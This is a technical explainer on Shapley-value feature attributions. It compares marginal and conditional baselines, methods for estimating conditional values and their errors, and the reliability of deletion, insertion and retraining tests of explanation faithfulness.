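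Sundararajan and Najmi further object that features a model treats alike can get different scores. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90% of rows and x₂ is 2 in 10%. At (2, 2), both baselines give scores of 0.1 and 0.9, because the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with these scores, since they explain why the prediction is above average, and the rarer value contributes more to that.

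The axioms support the marginal baseline over the conditional one. Marginal scores are an average of fixed-baseline scores, so they satisfy Dummy, linearity and the rule about rising features, as the scores from each fixed baseline do.

But scores can satisfy all three of these axioms and still depend on an output that no real case produces. For model B, the marginal scores at (1, 1) are 0 for a and 5 for b. Changing b to 0 leaves the output at 10, while changing a to 0 raises it to 20. The score of 5 correctly describes the function B, but it comes entirely from the order in which b is added before a, and half of that calculation runs the model on (0, 1), which never occurs in real cases.

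### Staying where the data are

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that outputs like the 20 should not influence an explanation. The data manifold is the part of input space where real data lie, which in the example is only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Training shapes the model's outputs there and hardly anywhere else. The conditional baseline uses only inputs on the manifold, so two models with the same outputs there must get the same explanation.

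They also question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" one feature and not another when the features are tied together. In the example, every real row satisfies a − b = 0, so adding any multiple of a − b to a model changes its formula but not its predictions on real data. Subtracting 10(a − b) from model A gives model C, 10b, which does not contain a but makes the same prediction as model A for every real person.

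This matters if a is a person's sex. A developer who has to hide model A's reliance on sex can deploy model C instead. The marginal score for sex then drops from 5 to 0, and nobody's decision changes. Both conditional scores stay at 2.5.

Frye and colleagues tried this on data about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when the recorded sex was flipped. The two versions agreed on more than 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal score for sex fell to zero after the further training, while the conditional scores of the two versions were similar.

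Sundararajan and Najmi use almost the same situation to argue against the conditional baseline. If a fairness rule forbids a model to use some feature and the model doesn't use it, the conditional baseline may still give that feature a high score and lead an auditor to accuse the developer wrongly. Model C never reads the sex field, but its outputs differ between the sexes just as much as model A's do. An auditor who cares about unequal outcomes needs to know that sex predicts the output, so the marginal score of zero will mislead her. The conditional score of 2.5 will mislead an auditor who is checking whether the program reads a prohibited field. That score is also the same for A and C, so she can't use it to tell whether the model uses sex directly or through a proxy.

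Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two-thirds were. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

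The cause was that mixing the features of two ordinary points with different hidden values produces a point whose features are inconsistent with one another, which is what the detector is meant to flag. The marginal baseline was creating outliers and averaging over them. This seems to be the best evidence for the conditional baseline, but it has two limits. Frye and colleagues based the "right answer" on how they made the data, and didn't separately check which features the detector relied on. They also knew the exact conditional distribution because they had specified it themselves.

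### Consistency with the laws of probability

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional baseline in another way. A classifier's output is an estimate of the probability of a class given all the features. They propose to read v(S) as the corresponding estimate given only the features in S. The laws of probability then connect the two:

v(S) = Σ f(x_S, z) × P(X_R = z | X_S = x_S), summed over the possible values z of the removed features

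This is the conditional value function. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, no other way of removing features gives estimates consistent with the model's predictions. They prove the same for models that estimate an expected value instead of a probability.

The marginal baseline gives inconsistent estimates for Model B. On real data, the model's output is always 0 or 10. But v({b}) is 15 at b = 1, so the estimated expected output given b = 1 is higher than any output that occurs on real data. At b = 0, v({b}) is 5. The two values of b are equally common, so the average of v({b}) should equal the overall average output of 5, but it is 10.

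Under the same reading, a zero baseline is consistent with an imaginary dataset in which every row is zero, and the product of marginals is consistent with a dataset whose features are independent. Consistency with some dataset is therefore a weak requirement, and the conclusion depends on requiring consistency with the real data.

If the model is also as accurate as any model could be, the conditional v(S) equals the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.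 If a model is good enough, its conditional scores therefore show which features carry information about the outcome.

The argument is valid if v(S) is a prediction from partial information, but Janzing and colleagues treat v(S) as the result of an experiment on a program. An experiment that feeds the program impossible inputs may well return a number outside the program's usual range without violating the laws of probability. Covert and colleagues concede that features a model doesn't use may appear important under their approach, and that interventional methods may be better for people who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

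### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the two baselines suit different questions. The marginal baseline is "true to the model" and the conditional baseline is "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with a linear model trained on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index, so the marginal score for body mass index is zero for everyone. The conditional score isn't, because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use. Including body mass index among the features to explain also lowered the conditional scores of the other four.

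Chen, Janizek and colleagues give one application for each side. In the first, a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and applicants want to know what to change. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

This result was close to guaranteed because they measured risk in log odds, the scale on which the bank's model is linear. On that scale, setting feature i to its mean changes the prediction by exactly wᵢ(mean − xᵢ), which is the marginal score with its sign reversed. The test therefore measures almost the same quantity as the marginal score, so it shows what the scores mean but isn't independent evidence for them. For a nonlinear model, the two quantities can differ. In model B, replacing b alone at (1,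 1) never changes the output, although b has the entire marginal score.

In the other application, from cancer research, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, picked at random. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. The conditional baseline gives some credit back to the dropped genes.

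Here the researchers care about biology rather than this particular lasso, so sharing credit makes sense, as the example of a and b shows. If two genes always rise and fall together, researchers cannot tell from the data which of them matters, and a laboratory should test both. Scores of 2.5 and 2.5 reflect this, while 5 and 0 would reflect an accident of fitting. Credit can also be shared by changing the model instead of the baseline. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, the model shared the credit and the marginal scores reflected that.

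Chen, Janizek and colleagues regard both questions as legitimate, but say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. That seems right for debugging or contesting a particular system, at least as long as it behaves reasonably on unrealistic inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more pessimistic. It argues that Shapley values fail as measures of feature importance in general, partly because they don't match what people expect of an explanation, and cautions against using them except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

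### Can a compromise satisfy both sides?

Ideally, a method would ignore the model's behaviour on impossible inputs and also give unused features a score of zero. Models A and C show that it can't always do both. Suppose we require that

- models that agree on all real data get the same scores,
- a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero, and
- the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

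Model A doesn't use b and model C doesn't use a, so each model's unused feature must get zero. The two models agree on all real data, so their scores must also be the same, which means both features must get zero in both models. But the scores must add up to 10 − 5 = 5, so any method has to violate at least one of these requirements. The marginal baseline gives A and C different scores, and the conditional baseline gives unused features nonzero scores. Ablation scores with a conditional baseline don't add up to 5, because removing either feature alone changes nothing when its value can be inferred from the other, so both scores are zero.

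When the features are less tightly linked, there is more room. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept the argument that removal is an intervention but restrict it to a region Z of realistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R), counting only filled-in inputs that lie in Z ]

In the simplest case, one draws replacement values from the whole dataset, as with the marginal baseline, and discards any combination of replaced and remaining features that falls outside Z, the set of realistic inputs. The probabilities of the combinations that are left are then divided by the total probability of landing in Z. In practice, a second model trained to recognise unrealistic inputs identifies which combinations to discard.

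ManifoldShap weights the remaining values differently from the conditional baseline. For the 22-year-old applicant, it rules out incomes that no 22-year-old could plausibly have, but weights the others by how common they are among people of all ages, whereas the conditional baseline uses how common they are among 22-year-olds. Taufiq and colleagues report that ManifoldShap scores depend much less on correlations in the data than conditional scores do, and that changing the model outside Z does not affect them.

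In the two-model example, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). When b = 1, a must also be 1, so ManifoldShap gives the conditional scores, 2.5 and 2.5. If the features are less closely linked, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each making up 45% of the data and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each making up 5%, the marginal scores for model A at (1, 1) are still 5 and 0, but the conditional scores are 3 and 2. ManifoldShap then gives 5 and 0 if Z includes all four inputs, and 2.5 and 2.5 if Z excludes the two rare ones. The compromise can therefore match the marginal scores or come close to the conditional ones, depending on how rare an input must be to count as unrealistic.

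*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) introduces a different compromise, Joint Baseline Shapley. It uses a fixed baseline but multiplies each output by p, the probability (or density) of that input in the data, so impossible inputs contribute nothing. With a zero baseline in the original example, every value of v is zero except v({a, b}) = 10 × ½ = 5, so a and b each score 2.5 in both models. But these scores sum to only 5, while the model's output rises by 10 between the baseline and the input. As Taufiq and colleagues object, the method explains the product f × p and not the model f.

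They construct a case where this goes badly wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the model be f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so the factors with x₁ cancel in the product f × p. The method, averaged over random baselines, then gives x₁ a score of zero for every input, even though the model depends only on x₁.

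*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still uses interventions, but on the real world instead of the input fields. If an applicant pays off a debt, her monthly expenses may fall as well, and the explanation should count both effects. For linear models with two features, causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones when a common cause links the features and the conditional ones when each feature influences the other. In the example, suppose b causes a. Setting b to 1 then makes a equal 1 too, so model A's scores are 2.5 and 2.5, and b's score comes from its effect on a. If a causes b instead, setting b doesn't change a, and the scores are 5 and 0. Causal Shapley values make sense for an applicant who plans to change her circumstances, but they require knowing which feature causes which, and this often can't be determined from the data alone.

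### What the software does

KernelSHAP uses the marginal baseline. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, offers both the marginal baseline and an older "path-dependent" option. Recent releases default to the marginal one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The path-dependent option sends the input down each tree and, wherever the tree splits on a removed feature, averages the results of the branches, weighting each by how many rows of the data followed it.

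Covert and colleagues describe the path-dependent option as a rough approximation of the conditional baseline that is not consistent with any distribution of the data. In their drug-use experiment, Frye and colleagues found that its scores were not close to the conditional ones and roughly followed the marginal ones. This can happen with model A, which as a tree has a single split, on a. When we remove a and keep b = 1, the method weights the two branches equally, because half the data followed each, and returns 5, the marginal value. The conditional value is 10 because a and b are always equal, but nothing in the tree records that. This option is therefore unreliable for conditional scores. The package shapr offers several estimators of the conditional baseline.

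Ease of understanding is another reason to ignore the remaining features when filling in values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations clearest with the product-of-marginals baseline, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs than the marginal baseline. But their ratings reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which itself uses the conditional baseline, calls the choice "not a settled matter". Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP scores by default for tabular data, and also discussing the conditional scores when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. For model A, that would mean reporting 5 for a and 0 for b, and adding that b predicts the output as well as a does.

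## How are conditional replacement values estimated, and how wrong can they be?

In the two-model example, b = 1 always meant a = 1, so we could read the conditional distribution from the table. With real data, we have to estimate a separate conditional distribution of the removed features for every subset of kept features except the empty and full ones. A model with d features has 2^d − 2 such subsets, which is 254 for 8 features and 16,382 for 14. The marginal baseline avoids this work because the same rows of data can supply values for the removed features in every subset.

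Few rows, if any, match the input exactly on the kept features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. If this person's own row is the only match, averaging over the matching rows gives an estimate of v({height}) equal to the model's prediction for this person, as if height alone determined it.

Estimators handle the lack of exact matches in two ways. Some draw replacement values from an estimated distribution, run the model on each completed input, and average the outputs. Others train a second model to predict that average from the kept features, without drawing replacement values.

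### Drawing replacement values

The simplest method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. The training data supply the means, standard deviations and correlations, and a standard formula then gives the conditional distribution for any subset. If we keep one feature x and remove one feature z, and their correlation is ρ, the replacement values for z follow a normal distribution with

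mean = μ_z + ρ (σ_z / σ_x)(x − μ_x)

standard deviation = σ_z √(1 − ρ²)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two features. Suppose the lender's applicants have an average age of 40 with a standard deviation of 12, and an average income of $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the correlation is 0.6, a 22-year-old's replacement incomes have a mean of $32,000 and a standard deviation of $16,000. About 2% of them are negative, because real incomes don't follow a bell curve.

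A Gaussian copula fixes this problem. It converts each value to the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, draws replacements on that scale, and converts them back using the percentiles of the real data, so replacement incomes stay within the range of real incomes. But it still assumes that the features depend on each other in the way normal variables do. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that these methods also don't support categorical features unless users first convert them to numbers.

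In 2021, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed a method that assumes no particular distribution and instead gives more weight to similar rows. Olsen and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Measure how far each training row is from the input on the kept features, allowing for the features' scales and correlations.
2. Turn each distance into a weight that shrinks as the distance grows. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly it shrinks.
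3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they hold, say, 95% of the total weight.
4. Fill in the removed features from each of these rows, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

A very wide bandwidth counts every row as similar, which reduces the method to the marginal baseline, while a narrow one makes the average depend on a handful of rows. Close matches also become rarer as more features are kept, so no bandwidth works well for every subset.

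Generative models learn the distribution from the data. One such model, ctree, builds a decision tree for each subset to group the training rows by their kept features, then draws replacements from the rows in the input's group. Another, VAEAC, is a single neural network for all subsets. It is trained to reconstruct randomly hidden features of the training rows, and can then generate many plausible incomes for a given age. Chen and colleagues note that such a model describes only the data, so researchers can reuse it to explain any predictor trained on the same dataset. They also warn that it is hard to check whether the model has learned all the conditional distributions accurately.

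### Predicting the average output

A regression model trained to predict f(x) from the kept features alone, by minimizing squared error, estimates the conditional v(S) directly, because the average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. The model is trained on the real rows, with the explained model's outputs as targets.

One can train a separate regression model for each subset of features or a single surrogate for all of them. The surrogate receives the kept values, zeros in the empty slots, and a yes-or-no column for each feature that records whether that feature is missing. These columns let it distinguish a customer with no savings from a customer whose savings have been removed. However, training it on every subset of every row quickly becomes computationally demanding. Olsen and colleagues calculate that 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and more than 65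 million with 16.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no second model because it uses the row counts already stored in the tree. The order of the splits determines whether these counts reflect the dependence between features. Suppose a and b agree in 90% of rows, with 0 and 1 equally common for each, and we keep b = 1 in model A. The correct value of v({b}) is 9, but a tree that splits only on a returns 5. A tree that splits on b first and then on a makes the same predictions but returns 9, because its counts below b = 1 include only rows with b = 1. Chen and colleagues classify this method as biased but free of variance, so a wrong answer can look reliable because repeated runs give identical scores.

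### How the errors reach the scores

Let e(S) be the estimated v(S) minus the true one. The Shapley formula turns these errors into an error in the score:

error in φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S) ]

The weights add up to 1, so a feature's score can be wrong by up to twice the largest error in v. Checking the sum of the scores doesn't reveal such errors, because the sum depends only on v(N) and v(∅), which are both easy to get right. Errors in v for the other subsets shift credit between features without changing the sum.

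Consider models A and B again at (1, 1), with a and b always equal in the data. In both models, a and b should each score 2.5. Suppose that when we keep b = 1, the estimator fills in the impossible value a = 0 one time in five. Model A returns 0 on (0, 1) and model B returns 20, so v({b}) becomes 8 for A and 12 for B instead of 10. In model A, a then scores 3.5 and b scores 1.5, while in model B these scores are reversed. The two models agree on all real data but again get different explanations, which the conditional baseline was meant to prevent.

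Rare mistakes can matter more if the model gives extreme outputs for inputs outside the data distribution. If model B returned 1,000 on (0, 1), filling in a = 0 once in a hundred draws would raise v({b}) to 19.9. The scores would then be −2.45 for a and 7.45 for b, though they would still add up to 5.

Regression estimators avoid this problem because they learn only from the model's outputs on real rows, where A and B are identical. The same training procedure therefore gives both models the same scores, though these may be wrong if the regression fits badly, for example by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

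### How large are the errors in practice?

Measuring the error in a conditional Shapley value requires the true value, which is usually known only for simulated data. Olsen and colleagues generated eight normally distributed features, trained models on 1,000 rows, and compared the estimated Shapley values with the true ones for 250 inputs. When the features were correlated, the methods that assume a normal distribution usually had the smallest errors, which is unsurprising because the data met that assumption. Separate linear regressions did best for a purely linear model but did poorly for models with interactions.

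The sampling methods spent most of their time running the explained model. With a fairly slow model, 250 draws for each of 254 feature subsets at each of 250 inputs required nearly 16 million runs. Drawing from a conditional normal distribution took 37 minutes of processor time and marginal draws took 36, so conditioning added only about a minute. A flexible regression method called projection pursuit trained in under two minutes and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second. Two neural-network surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours, almost all for training.

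Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, try to match the accuracy of separate models without training them. They use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training. To estimate v(S), they give it a table containing only the columns in S, with the explained model's outputs as the prediction target.

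In a repeat of the hardest simulation from the 2023 comparison, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, but the methods that assume a normal distribution were still ahead. Those methods did notably worse when the data came from a different distribution.

Olsen and Christensen also used real datasets, for which the true scores are unknown. There they measured the average squared difference between the prediction and the estimated v(S), a criterion that Frye and colleagues proposed. It works because v(S) is a conditional average, so over many inputs

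average of (f(x) − v̂(S))² = average of (f(x) − v(S))² + average of (v(S) − v̂(S))²

where v̂(S) is the estimate. The middle term is the same for every estimator, so a lower total means a better estimate of v. But the total doesn't show how much of it is estimation error, and a good average says little about any single explanation.

The table shows this criterion and the running time for three of the datasets: abalone (8 features), diabetes (10) and wine (11). The TabPFN results use version 2.5-R, which averages eight runs and was also pretrained on real data.

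| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 9.144 (4 min) | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.145 (4 h) |
| VAEAC | 1.180 (11 h 48 min) | 0.128 (22 min) | 0.093 (6 h 10 min) |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 (2 h 31 min) | 0.143 (1 h) | 0.071 (9 h 21 min) |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.142 (4 min) | 0.125 (14 min) | 0.129 (29 min) |

TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods on a CPU, so their running times are only roughly comparable. The marginal draws do worst on all three datasets because they estimate a different quantity. The gap is largest for the abalone data, whose continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89.

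Olsen and Christensen conclude that TabPFN is usually the best method and otherwise only marginally worse, but the wine results don't fit this description. TabPFN's figure of 0.129 is nearly twice that of the random forests, and the ratio of the actual errors must be even larger because both figures include the same unavoidable term. The model being explained on the wine data was itself a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, while TabPFN does better with smooth models. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended a regression method similar in form to the model being explained. On the fourth dataset, census data with 14 features, TabPFN scored 0.029 against 0.027 for VAEAC. TabPFN took about three days, compared with 35 days for a tree-based competitor.

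TabPFN can also act as a single surrogate, with the removed features marked as missing, but this worked badly. On the abalone data, one version scored 7.3, not far below the 9.1 for marginal draws. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because the synthetic tables used for pretraining rarely had whole columns missing. Adding rows with missing columns to TabPFN's input table improved the results considerably.

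### Can one put an error bar on a conditional score?

All of these estimators return a number without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds confidence intervals for a feature's global importance, but not for its score in a single prediction. Global importance here means how much adding the feature to S reduces the squared difference between f(x) and v(S), averaged over all rows and all orders of adding features.

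The method splits the data into three parts and estimates the conditional distribution for each part from the other two. It then calculates an importance for every row and uses the spread of these values to calculate the standard error. When any method squares an estimated v(S), random noise in the estimate makes the squared difference too large on average. To remove this bias, the paper calculates the difference separately from each half of the draws and multiplies the two results.

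With 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations, close to the intended rate. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rate dropped to 73% and 68% for those features. In another set of simulations at the same correlation, increasing the data from 500 to 2,000 rows lowered the rate for one of the two features from 76% to 46%. The calculated standard error halved, but the actual spread of the estimates only fell from 0.51 to 0.46. The paper calls the estimator consistent because its average error shrank towards zero, but a single estimate from 2,000 rows was hardly more reliable than one from 500.

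Fitting the wrong type of distribution also lowers coverage. The paper simulated two features that are most strongly linked at low values and fitted a Gaussian copula, which cannot represent this pattern. Coverage for the two features dropped to 80% and 88%. The paper proves an upper limit on the bias from such a mismatch. This limit grows with the square root of a standard measure of the distance between the true and fitted copulas. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends reporting a single importance for the whole group of correlated features.

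### The marginal baseline and its background set

The marginal baseline has a much simpler source of error. Software averages over a limited number of rows, called the background set. If the rows are chosen at random, the estimate of v(S) is correct on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows.

For model B at (1, 1), the marginal score of b is 10 times the share of background rows that are (0, 0). The correct score is 5, and the typical error is 0.5 with 100 random rows and 0.25 with 400. Rerunning the calculation with new rows reveals this error, whereas repeated runs of a conditional estimator can give nearly the same wrong score each time.

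An error of this size can still change which feature ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times with 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. The scores changed little, but the highest were so close that small changes reordered them. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

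A larger background set reduces the noise. In tests on one dataset and one model, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that both scores and rankings became more stable as the background set grew. It recommends using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set, but doubling the rows doubles the number of model runs. With 100 rows and up to 1,024 subsets, explaining 9,000 predictions took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The 2022 study suggests timing a pilot of about 100 rows before choosing a size.

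When the background set has to be small, Chen and colleagues suggest grouping the rows with k-means clustering and using each group's centre as a background row. This covers the data more evenly than a few random rows. Hwang and colleagues found that it made repeated runs agree much more closely, but the scores were often further from those computed with the full training set. On the credit data, the average distance was three to eight times that for random rows. For a decision tree, they compared the top three features with those from the full data, using a threshold based on randomly perturbed rankings. The difference exceeded the threshold in 89% of comparisons for cluster centres and 6% for random rows. Cluster centres are averages, so like the mean baseline they may not resemble any real row. Replacing the data with them changes the baseline itself, which more runs cannot correct.

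## How can faithfulness be tested when the test itself removes features?

Suppose we have explained one prediction twice, once with a zero baseline and once with a marginal baseline, and want to know which explanation is more faithful. The deletion test can compare them, but it also needs a baseline. Using zeros favors the zero-baseline explanation, because the test then runs the model on the same kind of inputs that produced that explanation's scores. Drawing replacements from the data favors the marginal explanation for the same reason.

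*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) acknowledges this problem for language models. One of the methods it compares, Value Zeroing, measures how much setting a word's features to zero changes the prediction. The paper says that, in theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability. This claim is slightly too strong, because the tests remove words in groups, and removing two redundant words together can change the output a lot even if removing either one alone barely changes it. The paper tracks how often the predicted class flips instead of the predicted probability, which may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage.

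Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) make the test the training objective in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They train a neural network to produce heat maps with the best possible area under the insertion or deletion curve. At each training step, they keep the k highest-ranked features for a random k, fill in the rest, and adjust the network to bring the explained model's output closer to its output on the full input. They explicitly assume that the curves define faithfulness, and the method makes sense under that assumption. A good score on the curves then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The heat maps also passed a test of whether they change when the explained model's weights are randomized, which is more informative.

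Another common test checks whether the scores add up to the prediction minus the output on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method with this property built in passes automatically.

### Which explanation wins for a linear model?

For a linear model, we can work out which explanation gets the best deletion score. Let b be the test's fixed baseline, and let

cᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ)

As before, this is both the Shapley value of feature i and the drop in output when the test removes it, whatever else is missing. If the test removes the features in the order u₁, u₂, …, u_d, the outputs after each removal add up to

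d × f(x) − [ d × c(u₁) + (d − 1) × c(u₂) + … + 1 × c(u_d) ]

The first feature removed counts d times because its removal affects every output that follows, while the last counts only once. A smaller total is better, so the best order runs from the largest c to the smallest. An explanation that uses the same fixed baseline as the test gives this order, so no other explanation can score better.

The example model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). The table also includes a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it.

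| Test baseline | Output without feature 1 | Output without feature 2 | Output without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Added noise, on average | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

With a baseline of zeros, the output falls fastest if feature 2 is removed first. With the baseline (0, 4), it falls fastest if feature 1 is removed first. The noise averages ½, so on average it changes the output by half the feature's weight, which is 1.5 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. A test that scores the size of the change therefore ranks feature 1 first. The zero test ranks features by weight times input (3 and 5), while the noise test ranks them by weight alone (3 and 1), so the two orders are opposite.

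Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state this result as two propositions about well-known attribution methods. In a linear model with a zero test baseline, the best methods are those that rank by wᵢxᵢ:

- Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value
- Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline
- occlusion with zeros
- RISE, which averages the output over many random masks that keep the feature (in a linear model, this gives a constant plus half of wᵢxᵢ)

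With added noise, the best methods are supposed to be Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both return wᵢ for a linear model.

The second proposition has a sign error. Picard and colleagues define the best deletion score as the lowest, but noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when the weights are positive. The lowest score therefore comes from disturbing the features with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the Saliency ranking. In the example, feature 2 would go first under both zeros and noise. With positive weights, the proposition holds if the test scores the size of the change or subtracts the noise. The general conclusion holds even without this correction. At the input (1, 1), removing feature 1 first scores better in the zero test, while removing feature 2 first scores better in the noise test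 when the lowest output counts as best.

Noise is also an odd way to remove a feature because it leaves the original value in place, which violates the requirement that v(S) not depend on the values of removed features. The noise test measures how sensitive the output is to a small disturbance, so it's unsurprising that gradients do well on it.

Insertion tests have the same problem as deletion tests, because inserting features from most to least important produces the same inputs as deleting them from least to most important, as long as both tests use the same baseline. In practice, the two tests usually use different baselines. Møller and colleagues follow the standard set by *RISE*, which uses zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. If a method does well on one test and badly on the other, the change of baseline may be the only reason.

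### Rankings on photographs

Picard and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They compared more than 15 attribution methods using the deletion test on over 2,000 images, and repeated the comparison with 11 baselines, including zeros, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking changed a great deal with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method.

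Researchers often use removal tests to show that their new method is better than existing ones. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) observe that such studies usually report a single set-up. Their example compares three methods using two ways of filling in removed regions and two orders of removal (most or least important first). Integrated Gradients ranked first in two of the four combinations and last in the other two.

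For the insertion test, Picard and colleagues used 14,000 explanations and the same 11 baselines. The rankings were much more stable, but the researchers doubt that this makes the test reliable. At each step, they measured how unusual the image was to the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

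Part of this difference comes from how the tests are scored. With a good explanation, the insertion curve rises early and stays high, so most of the area under it comes from images that are still largely baseline. The deletion curve falls early, so most of its area comes from images that are still nearly complete. A better explanation therefore makes the insertion score depend more on unusual images.

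Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rankings agree because the test always starts with an unusual image and favours whichever method returns the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. They also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, using 9 baselines and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was just as unreliable as before, and insertion rankings varied more than they had for ResNet-50.

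### Removing information without producing strange images

A good test baseline should remove the information in a region and leave an image that still resembles the network's training images. Picard and colleagues measured the removal by how low the network's class scores fell, and the resemblance by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. This makes sense because filling a region without regard to its surroundings breaks the structure of the photograph.

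An image generator can fill the removed region to match its surroundings, but it may put the information back. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heat map highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes it first. The generator then fills the gap with more snow and the classifier's output barely changes, so a correct explanation gets a bad score. In another example, one heat map selected pixels at random and another in a structured way. The generator produced images with the same content from both, and the deletion scores were identical.

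A conditional baseline has the same problem with tabular data. It keeps the test realistic, but the test can't detect the effect of any feature whose value can be inferred from the others, such as either of the two features a and b that are always equal.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the test baseline should depend on the model but not on the image. The network confidently predicted a class for most of the plain baseline images they tried, although a person would see nothing in them. They therefore search for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer's output depends almost entirely on its bias terms. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjust only its phase. The resulting images look very different for different networks.

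This baseline removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data. But Picard and colleagues report no ranking of attribution methods with it, so we don't know whether it would make rankings more reliable. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, and it makes the activations small only for the complete baseline image, while a deletion test mostly uses photographs with some patches of that image pasted in.

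### Retraining the model after removal

Instead of looking for a replacement that the model already handles well, we can train a model on the replacement. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the mean colour.
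3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods. The method whose top pixels cause the sharpest drop in accuracy is the best.

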